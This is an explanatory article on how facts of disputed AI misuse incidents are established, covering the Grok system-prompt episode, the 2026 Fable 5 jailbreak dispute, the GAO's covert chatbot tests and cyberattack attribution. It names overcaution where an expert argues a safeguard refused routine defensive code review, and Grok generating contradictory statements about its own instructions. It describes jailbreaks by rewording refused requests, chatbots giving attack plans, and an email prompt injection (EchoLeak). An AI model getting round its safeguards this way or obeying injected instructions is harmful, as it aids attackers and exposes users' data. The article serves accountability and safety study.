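# How the facts of disputed AI misuse incidents are established

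## What the parties to an AI incident can disagree about

The OECD defines an AI incident as any event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a hazard. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) starts from this definition.

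That definition covers both the use and the malfunction of AI systems. Incidents include a criminal getting a chatbot to write malware and a chatbot producing an unrequested false accusation against a real person. Very often the people involved agree that there was an incident but disagree about which kind it was. The company that built the system says someone got around its protections, while the person harmed says it had hardly any.

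### Who holds the evidence, and what they stand to lose

The developer, also called the lab, is the company that built and trained the AI model. It holds nearly everything an investigator could want, including the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the training data, the history of changes and the logs of conversations on its own service. It also tends to have the most to lose. SpaceX, the parent company of the developer xAI, warned in a 2026 stock-market filing that inquiries into sexualised images made with xAI's chatbot could bring lawsuits, liability and the loss of some markets, as Satter, Wang and Dastin reported for Reuters. Such risks give a company a stake in what investigators conclude about its chatbot. Ezell and colleagues note that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings with outsiders.

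A provider hosts or resells a model that another company built. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page, lists that model for sale from Anthropic itself and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. On Google's cloud the model's fast mode comes in an Anthropic-managed and a Google-managed version, and who holds the logs of a particular conversation presumably depends on which one the customer bought. A provider wants to keep both its customers and its supplier, and after an incident those two wishes can pull apart. (The European Union's AI Act uses "provider" for the developer, and "deployer" for the organisation that puts the system to work.)

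A user may be an individual typing into a chat window or a firm that builds the model into its own service. An individual has the conversation as it appeared on screen and knows which accounts and permissions they gave the system. A firm has much more: its logs, the instructions it wrote for the model, and a record of each action the model took through the firm's software. If the harm looks deliberate, the user is the suspect and has a strong incentive to describe the request as innocent.

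Victims often have the least evidence. Someone whose face appears in a fake nude has the picture and perhaps a link, but may never see the request that produced it. Victims want the abuse to stop and someone to be held liable. Governments have whatever evidence they can demand and, in security cases, intelligence that they may not publish. An agency that has already restricted a product, or declined to, would also like the facts to support its decision.

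*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) works through an invented case that shows how much it matters who holds the evidence. A financial firm deploys an assistant built on another company's model. Over several weeks the assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product, and it eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. There are five plausible causes: poisoned data in the model's later training, a corrupted entry in the document store the assistant searches, malicious instructions hidden in text the assistant read (a prompt injection), an update to the model, or a weak check on the assistant's power to move money.

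The firm, the developer and an outside regulator could all investigate honestly and still reach different conclusions, because they have access to different evidence. The firm can compare its logs, instructions and stored documents, and rerun the parts of the system it controls, but it cannot look inside the model. The developer can do that and also test for the poisoned data. Unless the others cooperate, the regulator sees only the inputs and outputs. It has to infer the rest by probing the system or a substitute for it, so its conclusion deserves much less confidence.

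The party best placed to investigate an incident is often also the party under suspicion. European law more or less allows this. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) explains that the AI Act requires the provider (the developer) to investigate a serious incident itself. The Act also forbids the provider to alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes before it has informed the authorities.

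### Jailbreak, misuse and system failure

Safeguards are measures, such as training, filters, access limits and monitoring, meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. One common safeguard is a safety classifier, a separate, smaller AI system that inspects requests and answers and blocks those it rates as dangerous. A jailbreak, or bypass, is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Misuse is a person's use of an AI system for a harmful or forbidden purpose, with or without a jailbreak. System failure is harmful behaviour that no user sought, caused by the model, the software around it or the way someone deployed it.

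In public arguments these words often serve as rival labels for one event, although nothing in the definitions makes them exclusive.

Misuse does not always require a jailbreak. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X asked xAI's chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, with requests as plain as "put her in a bikini", and Grok replied in public with the picture. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of such images, found that the conversations overwhelmingly had a single target each, which is consistent with individual users going after individual people. The study nonetheless concludes that the images are a platform-level risk and more than a collection of separate abuses. Both descriptions are accurate. A user wanted each picture, so this was misuse by the definition above, and a company had also chosen to put a tool that complied with such requests inside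 a social network. Further argument over which description to emphasize will not establish any new facts.

A jailbreak, for its part, can yield nothing harmful. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains one way this comes about. The company sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent, so as to miss fewer dangerous ones, and calls this extra zone a safety margin. A minor jailbreak typically gets a request into that margin and no further. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range of them. So the sentence "researchers jailbroke the model" can be true and mean very little. (Anthropic put the bypass behind its June 2026 dispute with the US government over Claude Fable 5 in the minor class, which was the developer's own verdict.)

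An incident can also be both misuse and a system failure. EchoLeak was a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal confidential data when it processed the email, without the user doing anything. Such an attack is a system failure because the user sought no harm, and it is also misuse because the attacker is using an AI system to steal. Ezell and colleagues, who take EchoLeak as their case study, note that the public advisories omit the material that would show how and why Copilot complied.

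### Five questions inside one dispute

People arguing about an incident tend to run several questions together. It helps to pull five of them apart:

- What happened?
- Who did it?
- By what mechanism?
- How much did it add to what was already possible?
- Who is responsible?

The parties can disagree about facts, such as whether the model produced the attack code. They can also disagree about whether to call the event a "breach", a "jailbreak" or an "attack", which depends on how those terms are defined. A fair share of the public dispute can turn out to be about which term to use.

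Attribution, the judgment of who carried out an attack and on whose behalf, is also a factual question, but the evidence is mostly indirect. It can involve identifying the account that sent the request, then the person who used the account, then any company or state that person worked for. Each step is usually less certain than the one before, and the parties may stop at different steps.

The mechanism is also a matter of fact, but an incident can have several causes at once. In the case of the financial assistant, a corrupted document and a weak check on payments might both have been necessary. Naming one of them "the cause" is a judgment, and people tend to make it with a remedy or a culprit in mind. Ezell and colleagues sort causes into system factors (such as training or standing instructions), contextual factors (such as a web page with hidden commands) and cognitive errors (such as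 misreading a request). They concede that the line between system and contextual factors can blur, and they recommend using whichever category best helps to find a fix. Sometimes even the developer cannot establish the cause. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users, OpenAI could say only that changes that had each looked beneficial "may have played a part" in combination.

The parties can disagree about how much the AI added. This is called capability gain, or uplift, and it means how much further a jailbreak takes an attacker than tools already widely available. Testers can measure it roughly by giving the same task to other models. The result depends on the baseline, which is a matter of definition and could be free software, last year's models or a hired expert. Anyone scoring a jailbreak's severity has to choose one. People also argue that other tools could have done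 the same when the question is whether anyone got past the safeguards, but that argument is only about uplift.

The facts of an incident limit who can reasonably be held responsible, but deciding who is responsible still takes judgment. The law can give a simple answer even when the causes are complicated. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* interprets the EU's AI Act as treating a chain of several services and a model as one system with one provider (again, the developer) and one deployer, however many parts contributed to the harm. Outside court, people can confuse how an incident happened with who is to blame without noticing. When a company announces that "an attacker bypassed our safeguards", it is describing how the incident happened, but most listeners will hear a claim about whose fault it was.

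### xAI's explanation for Grok, May 2025

On 14 May 2025 Grok began answering unrelated posts on X, including questions about baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a debunked claim that echoed public statements by xAI's founder, Elon Musk. Late the next day xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on the 14th. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes the statement. The modified prompt was the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company adds to each user's question. xAI wrote that the edit had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported that the company also said the edit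 had "circumvented" its review process for such changes.

Several outsiders were able to check what had happened. Aric Toler, a reporter at the New York Times, documented the pattern first, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). CNBC then reproduced the replies using several accounts, according to NBC DFW's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it ‘appears that I was instructed'* (2025). Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, gave Grok a photograph from a dog show and asked, "is this true?" Grok replied with a passage on attacks against white farmers. She told the Associated Press, in a story that Newsday (2025) republished, that somebody had evidently hard-coded the answer, because chatbot output normally varies and these replies kept making nearly identical points.

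Such tests became impossible within about a day, when the behaviour stopped. Many of the replies were also deleted, which makes later datasets less complete. *Asking Grok* (2026) collected 169,137 pairs of prompts and Grok replies from 7 March to 28 May 2025, a period that includes the episode, but excluded any pair if either half could no longer be retrieved.

Grok's own output did not help find the cause. On the Wednesday it generated text stating that it appeared to have been instructed to raise the topic, but by Thursday morning it was generating denials of any such programming. A supposed copy of the temporary prompt also circulated, which The Decoder sensibly captioned "according to Grok". A chatbot generates statements about its instructions the same way it generates any other text, so they can at most suggest what to check.

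Outsiders could only partly establish the mechanism. *Grok's 'white genocide' responses show how generative AI can be weaponized*, by Foulds, Feldman and Pan, reported in June 2025 that independent researchers had obtained similar replies by placing a short instruction ahead of the user's question. It told the model to regard the claims as true and to cite the song "Kill the Boer". A changed prompt was therefore enough to produce such replies, but this did not show that one had actually caused them, and the wording of the real edit was still unknown. xAI started publishing Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, but heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* found no evidence of any influence in the versions there. That would be expected if xAI had restored the old text before publishing it, or if the cause lay somewhere else. The Decoder gave some reason to consider the second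 explanation, pointing to tests from April in which Grok no longer named Musk and Donald Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said that the prompt had not changed. The company may have had other ways of steering the answers.

Outsiders could not check who made the edit because xAI gave no names, specifics or technical detail, as VentureBeat noted. The site listed three explanations that fitted xAI's statement equally well: a political stunt, a disgruntled employee, or an experiment that went wrong. An edit by an employee who is able to change the prompt is "unauthorised" only if a rule forbade it and nobody senior had waived that rule. If xAI's account is right, the incident was both misuse by an insider and, for the people asking about baseball, a system failure.

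Outsiders had more evidence about an incident three months earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025 users found a line in Grok's prompt, which anyone could then read, telling it to ignore sources that said Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the line and blamed a recent recruit from OpenAI. The public had seen the text before xAI explained it, but still had only xAI's word for who made the edit.

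Nobody seems to have verified the May explanation since. That August, Ezell and colleagues used the episode as an example of a system prompt causing an incident, citing the company's statement for the cause. PC Gamer was still quoting the same phrases in May 2026.

Later changes to Grok's prompt became easier to examine. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) reproduces dated edits to the published prompt from one week in July 2025, including a line telling Grok not to answer from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, New York Times reporters applied the historical prompts to Grok through its API to compare how older versions answered 41 political questions.

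Publication still has limits. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports the scores that Grok gave a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science in October 2025. On the website, the scores ranged from 10 to 92 at first and from 70 to 75 two weeks later. The average through the programming interface stayed at 24.8, and xAI had documented no change. The researchers infer that the configuration was silently changed on the website alone. A reconstruction through the programming interface, like the one at the Times, could miss such a change.

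### Kinds of evidence, and three tests for them

Disputes larger than this one draw on five kinds of evidence: tests that people repeat on the model, traces that an intruder leaves on computers, logs and other records of the AI system, investigations by outsiders whom the company lets in, and material that regulators, legislators or courts use legal powers to obtain. These can be compared on three points: who controls the evidence and whether that party could have withheld or altered it, whether someone else can repeat the observation, and which of the five questions the evidence answers.

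Until xAI reversed the edit, any user of X could get the same replies that CNBC duplicated, so no single party controlled this evidence and others could repeat the test. The replies show what happened but not who changed the prompt. xAI's internal record of edits would be the most likely place to find out which account made the change and whether anyone had approved it. However, only xAI would control that record, and no outsider could check it by repeating a login from 3:15 a.m.

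## Repeating a claimed jailbreak in the Fable 5 dispute

In June 2026 Anthropic switched off two new models for all customers worldwide because of a test that almost nobody could check, whereas anyone with an X account had been able to check what Grok was doing for about a day in May 2025. Researchers at Amazon had run the test and the US government had heard about it, but the report stayed private. Anthropic then repeated the test on other models and announced the results, which made the argument much more concrete but may have settled less than either side wanted.

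### From the release to the return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only through Project Glasswing, which gives vetted organisations Anthropic's strongest models for defending computer systems. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 above every other model, and above all but the most skilled people, at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can use). Fable 5's safeguards were therefore the main thing keeping the public from using those skills.

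On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report in which its researchers described getting past those safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and one of its providers. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites several media reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter himself. It is unclear whose idea the testing was, though a source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model.

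An Amazon spokesperson said that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that the company keeps such discussions private. This fits the Politico account but doesn't confirm anything about the report, including how serious Amazon thought the finding was.

The two sides describe Friday 12 June differently. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that on a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, says the formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m.

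The order was an export control, a legal restriction on passing goods or technology to foreigners. It covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

Senior technical staff from Anthropic travelled to Washington that weekend, and talks continued for two more weeks. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that the government restored access to Mythos 5 for around 100 organisations on 26 June. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to steps meant to limit abuse of Fable 5's cyber abilities. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter from Commerce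 Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that a licence was "no longer required". Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

### Did Anthropic refuse to fix it?

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, made the administration's case in a post on X. In Nolan's paraphrase, he wrote that a highly credible partner, trusted by both the company and the government, had found a jailbreak in Fable 5. He said the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly imposed the control after he refused. Sacks also denied any link to an earlier dispute, in which the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company declined contract terms that would have allowed "all lawful purposes".

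Unnamed officials went further in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, claiming that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to Mythos 5's full cyber abilities. If true, that would be close to the worst case for a model like this. They also said that Anthropic had dismissed the first warnings, even though the government had told it that this release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI.

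Anthropic's account differs on nearly every point. In its 12 June statement, the company wrote that the government had so far provided only "verbal evidence" of a potential narrow jailbreak, and that the letter gave no specifics about the security concern. Anthropic said it had seen a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already public, and had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. It did not explain where it had obtained the report. It added that its own teams, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch, and that none of them had found a universal jailbreak. The company argued that no developer could release a new model if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a product.

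A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything. This contradicts Sacks, though perhaps less directly than it seems. According to Politico, Amodei spent the calls arguing that the bypass was narrow. An official who wanted the model withdrawn that afternoon could reasonably have heard that argument as a refusal, while Amodei might have thought he was still discussing the evidence. Only a record of the calls, not a rerun of Amazon's prompts, could show what the government asked for and how Amodei answered.

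The potential danger was a better argument for the order than Anthropic's manners. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same model, so a hole in Fable 5's safeguards might give users access to everything Mythos 5 can do, and officials could hardly have known within a day how much this one exposed. The company that gave the warning had invested in Anthropic and had little obvious reason to exaggerate. The government could also undo a shutdown, as it later did, but not the harm from an attack. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market did not exceed the level Mythos had set, which would explain why the government acted only against this one.

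This argument justifies a short pause while someone finds out how extensive the jailbreak is, but not a claim that it was complete. It also does not explain why the government raised no objection before the release, when a source close to Anthropic says it had been notified several times.

The Commerce Department gave an explanation in July, when a House committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary whose bureau handles export controls. S&P Global (2026) reported that he would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's role. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, citing instead an official evaluation of the risk of letting the model spread. When asked if his own bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's centre for testing AI models. He also said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that no such review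 was required.

Kessler's answer is compatible with Sacks's story. The government had tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch, so it may already have had an assessment on file when Amazon called. If it began a new one after the call, it had less than a day to do it. S&P Global's account of the hearing doesn't include the evaluation's date or results, so outsiders cannot tell which happened.

### What Anthropic's re-tests found

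By 30 June Anthropic had spent two weeks reviewing the report with Amazon and the government, and it published more detail. Amazon's researchers had used prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The 12 June statement had mentioned the vulnerabilities but not the code.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models, most of them its own. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, were among the "less capable models" that could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could produce the exploit demonstration:

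- from Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8
- from OpenAI, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5
- from Moonshot, Kimi K2.7

This is good evidence about how much capability an attacker gains. If Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model, can write the demonstration, an attacker gains very little by jailbreaking Fable 5 to get it.

Still, the results are weaker evidence than the list of models suggests. Anthropic wrote that the models "could" do these things but gave no success rates, so a model that found a flaw on the fiftieth attempt would count the same as one that found it on the first. Anthropic also ran the comparison itself, while its product was off the market and its judgement was being criticised. Other people can use all of those models, but they can't repeat the exact tests without the code and prompts in Amazon's report.

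A bigger gap in the evidence is whether the technique would work on harder tasks. Matching the output in Amazon's report shows only that this output was ordinary. The officials quoted by Fox Business claimed that the technique unlocked everything. Applying it to tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models cannot would test that claim. Anthropic stated that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but the reruns it described cover only the tasks in the report. It may have tried harder ones too. The administration made the stronger claim and so has more to prove, but it has offered no example of a harder task that the technique unlocked.

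Anthropic also trained a new safety classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure applies to the specific technique, and a reworded version might get past the classifier more often. The company acknowledged that the classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

When the new classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration in Anthropic's own tests. If those tests are right, the classifier prevents very little harm. It may still have been worth building, both to reassure the government and to close a gap before someone widened it. But Anthropic's decision to build it is neither evidence nor an admission that the original finding was serious.

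Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have published a statement of its own. Anthropic's one-line summary gives no method, number or date, and Anthropic benefits from the finding. If accurate, the finding is awkward for the administration, because Kessler had named CAISI as the place where the government assesses such risks, and the old safeguards are the ones that Amazon got past. The finding is still compatible with the administration's concern, since a tester could think the safeguards excellent and worry about what the model could do if someone got past them. CAISI could clear up much of this by publishing a short account of its tests.

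### Katie Moussouris's reading of the report

One outsider, Katie Moussouris, has read the report and described it. She runs Luta Security, which helps organisations handle reports of software flaws. She created Microsoft's first bug bounty programme (which pays people who find flaws), sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee, and once helped negotiate exemptions for defensive work from an international export control agreement. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that Anthropic had shared the report with her privately and asked for her opinion, and that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it.

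By Moussouris's account, the researchers took open-source code with publicly listed vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review it for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to fix the code, and with several manual steps they turned the output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris concluded that this was not a bypass. Finding a flaw, fixing it and testing the fix is routine work for defenders, and she wrote that the prompts had worked because they were defensive requests.

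She mentions planted flaws, which Anthropic's statement of 12 June left out when it referred only to "previously known" vulnerabilities. The planted flaws matter because a model may recall a published flaw from its training data, but it has to find a newly planted one. She also describes manual work. If a person had to do several steps by hand, the technique was less of a ready-made weapon than some officials implied.

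She also helps explain how people could describe one piece of code so differently. Anthropic called it a demonstration of an exploit, and Moussouris wrote of scripts that test patches. Both could easily be honest descriptions of the same code, since an obvious way to test a patch is to try to trigger the flaw it is meant to fix. Whether to call the code an attack tool or a quality check depends on what someone means to do with it.

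Whether the technique was a bypass depends on the definition. Fable 5 refused a request and then did much the same work when the researchers asked in another way, which is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense of the word. Moussouris's objection is, in effect, that the safeguard should not have blocked the work in the first place. That may well be right, but it is a view about what the safeguard should block, and Anthropic, which made that decision, accepted that the technique bypassed it.

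She has the expertise to assess the paper, and she read it, which hardly anyone else commenting had done. But Anthropic chose her and gave her the paper, so readers cannot know whether another expert would have been more worried. She described reading the experiment, not rerunning it. She also took a side in the policy dispute by signing an open letter that asked the Commerce Secretary to lift the controls. These facts don't make her description of the experiment doubtful, and it matches what Anthropic had published, but they do suggest treating her verdict on the controls separately from that description.

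She predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would only weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic's new classifier did block the technique, so she was too pessimistic about a fix, at least if Anthropic's figure holds. But the classifier also raises more false alarms, so she was right that defenders would end up with a weaker model.

The open letter is weak evidence about the jailbreak because, by Moussouris's own account, the colleagues who signed it with her had not read the paper. Their signatures show that people who defend computer systems for a living thought the controls were harmful whatever the paper contained. That is a judgement about the controls' effects, and more signatures would not make it evidence about Fable 5.

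### A public jailbreak claim about the same model

Within days of the launch, a pseudonymous researcher known as Pliny also posted what he presented as a jailbreak of Fable 5. The outputs, unlike those behind Amazon's report, were public, but Anthropic disputed that they showed a jailbreak.

An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like bioweapons or sophisticated cyberattacks. In the spokesperson's view, the post only showed someone coaxing the model to continue after it had declined, a weakness that nearly all language models share. The strongest protections are classifiers that run separately from the model, so coaxing the model does not disable them. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Anthropic also said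 some of the posted outputs had not come from Fable 5 and others contained only general, publicly available information.

The point about separate classifiers is fair, but the definition is harder to accept. In its post of 30 June Anthropic itself counted even minor bypasses as jailbreaks. By that standard, persuading a model to continue past a refusal could count. Anthropic used a stricter meaning when it denied the public claim than when it explained the private one. (It has since begun drafting a shared scale of severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which might make such arguments shorter.)

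Repeating the prompt is a poor way to test the factual claim that some outputs came from elsewhere. A posted answer does not prove which model wrote it. Since the redeployment, a request to Fable 5 can receive an answer from Opus 4.8. Users get a notice when this happens, but they can crop it out of a screenshot. If others ran the same prompt and got a similar answer from Fable 5, that would show that the model can produce such text, but establishing the origin of the posted text would still require Anthropic's records.

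### The GAO's covert tests of four chatbots

In both disputes over Fable 5, the developer assessed the claim. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, independently tested AI chatbots by posing as ordinary customers and trying to get help with planning terrorist attacks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in November 2026, reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all provided such help. GAO ran the tests in spring 2026, before Fable 5 existed, so the results don't apply to that model.

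The GAO picked the four most used chatbots and randomly assigned each of them one of two scenarios, a homemade bomb meant to kill many people or an attack on the electrical grid. It ran each chatbot once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). The published report replaces the chatbots' names with letters and omits the prompts.

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the procedure in more detail. The investigators invented personas with little knowledge of AI and began with prepared prompts drawn from published research and government sources. When these failed on all four chatbots, the investigators improvised, using what the GAO calls common techniques for getting round safeguards. They planned to stop testing a chatbot once it produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without it. All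 four produced such information in less than 12 working hours.

The GAO's investigators checked the answers by consulting a bomb squad commander and an expert from an association of electric companies, seeing whether they could find the suggested materials, and visiting suggested sites. They built nothing, and the agency acknowledged that it could not verify every step. The visits also turned up mistakes. Mascaro (2026) reported in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, an Associated Press story, that one plan had roads in the wrong place and that high walls would have obscured the targets in another. The GAO still judged the plans viable, meaning that a person could probably carry them out, not that an attack would succeed.

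One run per chatbot is too few to rank the companies or estimate how often an ordinary user would succeed. A chatbot that provided a bomb plan might have refused the request about the grid, or vice versa. But one success each is enough to show that these safeguards can fail against a persistent person with no special access. The testers posed as people who knew little about AI, but they had read the research on getting past safeguards, and the GAO notes that a user's experience affects how long this takes.

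The agency also claimed that the chatbots added capability, because they assembled existing information into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. That seems plausible, but none of the four tests included a team doing the same planning with a search engine and a library, so "weeks or months" is an estimate. Anthropic's re-tests were better in this respect because they at least included a comparison for Fable 5.

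None of the companies seems to have denied the basic result. Google replied that the GAO had tested earlier models, and all four companies said their products had improved since. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can extract harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify the GAO's findings. It also objected to the comparison between models, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Anthropic had raised a similar complaint about verification in June, when it wanted to see more than the government would show it. The GAO shared its findings with companies that asked. It was surely right to withhold the prompts from the public, but outsiders therefore have to trust its account of the conversations.

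Testers can lose evidence if they do not save their conversations. According to Brinsa, two companies deleted parts of the chat history the day after testing, and the GAO could not determine whether this was a safeguard or an error.

### Intent, harm and rules

Repeating a test can show that a model behaves in a certain way, and giving the same task to weaker models can show whether that behaviour is unusual, but much of the Fable 5 dispute was about other things.

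One was intent. Amazon's researchers, a maintainer repairing her own software and a thief looking for a way in could all ask a model to fix the same piece of code and get the same answer. The GAO's investigators meant no harm and said whatever worked. Kevin Walsh, who directs the agency's audits of IT and cybersecurity, said that working out the motive behind a question is "currently beyond this technology". A rerun can't establish motive either, because it repeats only the words of the request.

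Reproducing the jailbreak also cannot establish whether anyone used it to cause harm, only that they could have. Semafor reported, as Nolan recounts, that the government suspected a China-linked group of having already used the jailbreak that Amazon found. If confirmed, this would have been the most important fact in the dispute. But Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised it with the company. Checking it would require looking for the group's accounts in Anthropic's logs, which the company keeps for 30 days for Fable 5 partly for this reason, or for traces on victims' computers.

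It was also not obvious in June 2026 which rule anyone might have broken. The executive order that officials cited called for a voluntary scheme to give the government early access to models. The Commerce Department's letter imposed a new licence requirement and did not depend on any finding of misconduct. Sacks complained that Anthropic had refused a request, which a company may do without breaking a law.

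Even when a written rule exists, someone has to decide what to count when applying it. After the GAO's tests, OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and concluded, according to Brinsa, that three (about 1%) fell short of its current policy. The GAO instead looked at the conversation as a whole and found that it contained a viable plan for an attack.

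## How cyberattacks are attributed, and Anthropic's 2025 espionage report

Officials reportedly suspected that a China-linked group had used the Fable 5 jailbreak. Proving this would take the same detective work as tracing any other computer intrusion, which people have done for about forty years. In 1986 Cliff Stoll, a system administrator at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, noticed intruders copying the lab's data. He spent months tracing them with telephone companies and with police in the United States and West Germany, until the police caught them. *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a study for the American research organisation RAND, begins its history of attribution with this case. Security companies now sell such investigations and governments run their own. AI developers started investigating more recently, and they begin with rather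 different evidence.

### From a trace to a culprit

Lin (2016) points out in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* that how far investigators need to trace an attack depends on what people plan to do with the answer. An administrator who only wants to block the traffic needs to know which computers it came from. In a lawsuit over stolen data, the thief's motive can matter. Eichensehr (2020) notes that judges assessing the plaintiffs' risk of harm have assumed that hackers are criminals intent on fraud.

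A government that wants to impose sanctions must identify who was responsible, and the facts alone may not settle that. An attack from computers inside a country does not implicate its government. Leaders can order an attack, quietly encourage it, or know about it and do nothing. Davis and colleagues ask how an accusation should be worded when leaders only encouraged or tolerated the attack.

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides attribution into three layers. On the technical layer, investigators ask how the intruders got in and what they did. On the operational layer, they ask what kind of attack it was and what kind of attacker could have carried it out. On the strategic layer, they ask who was responsible and why. A log file can show how someone entered a network, but it seldom shows why. Investigators go back and forth between the layers, and a political tip-off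 sometimes comes before any technical clue.

The technical work often begins with an indicator of compromise, a trace of an intrusion that others can look for in their own systems. It can be as simple as a server's address, or it can be a hash, a kind of fingerprint that software calculates from a file and that stays the same as long as the file does. Some indicators are patterns of behaviour, such as a certain style of deceptive email to junior staff followed by remote logins.

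Investigators then examine the attackers' software and servers. Widely available hacking tools reveal little because so many people use them, but rare code is stronger evidence. Researchers were fairly sure that whoever wrote Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had also written a spying program called Duqu, because the two shared important parts that hardly anyone else could have had. Attackers also reuse servers to save money, which can help investigators link one break-in to another. If a server was rented, the company that owns it may have registration records.

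Attackers' habits also provide clues. When the United States charged five Chinese army officers in 2014, prosecutors pointed out that the attackers' control servers went quiet at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found Spanish slang in a spying program called Careto. Rid and Buchanan warn that attackers can easily fake working hours and language, but investigators still use them to support conclusions reached on other grounds. Mistakes are often better evidence. The man who ran Silk Road, an online drug market, advertised it under a username he also used in a post that gave his real email address.

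On the operational layer, analysts add what they know about politics and the target, and form competing explanations. They might ask what preparation the attack needed. Stuxnet's makers had to know the exact configuration of Iran's centrifuges and probably needed real ones to practise on, which ruled out nearly everyone. Analysts can also look for a person who connects the traces to an organisation. In 2014 a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike traced the nickname "cpyy" from an intrusion to a man called Chen Ping, and then to his online photo album. Buildings in the photos led the researcher to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Rid and Buchanan found this convincing, though they report that other leading security firms are more sceptical of such research into personas.

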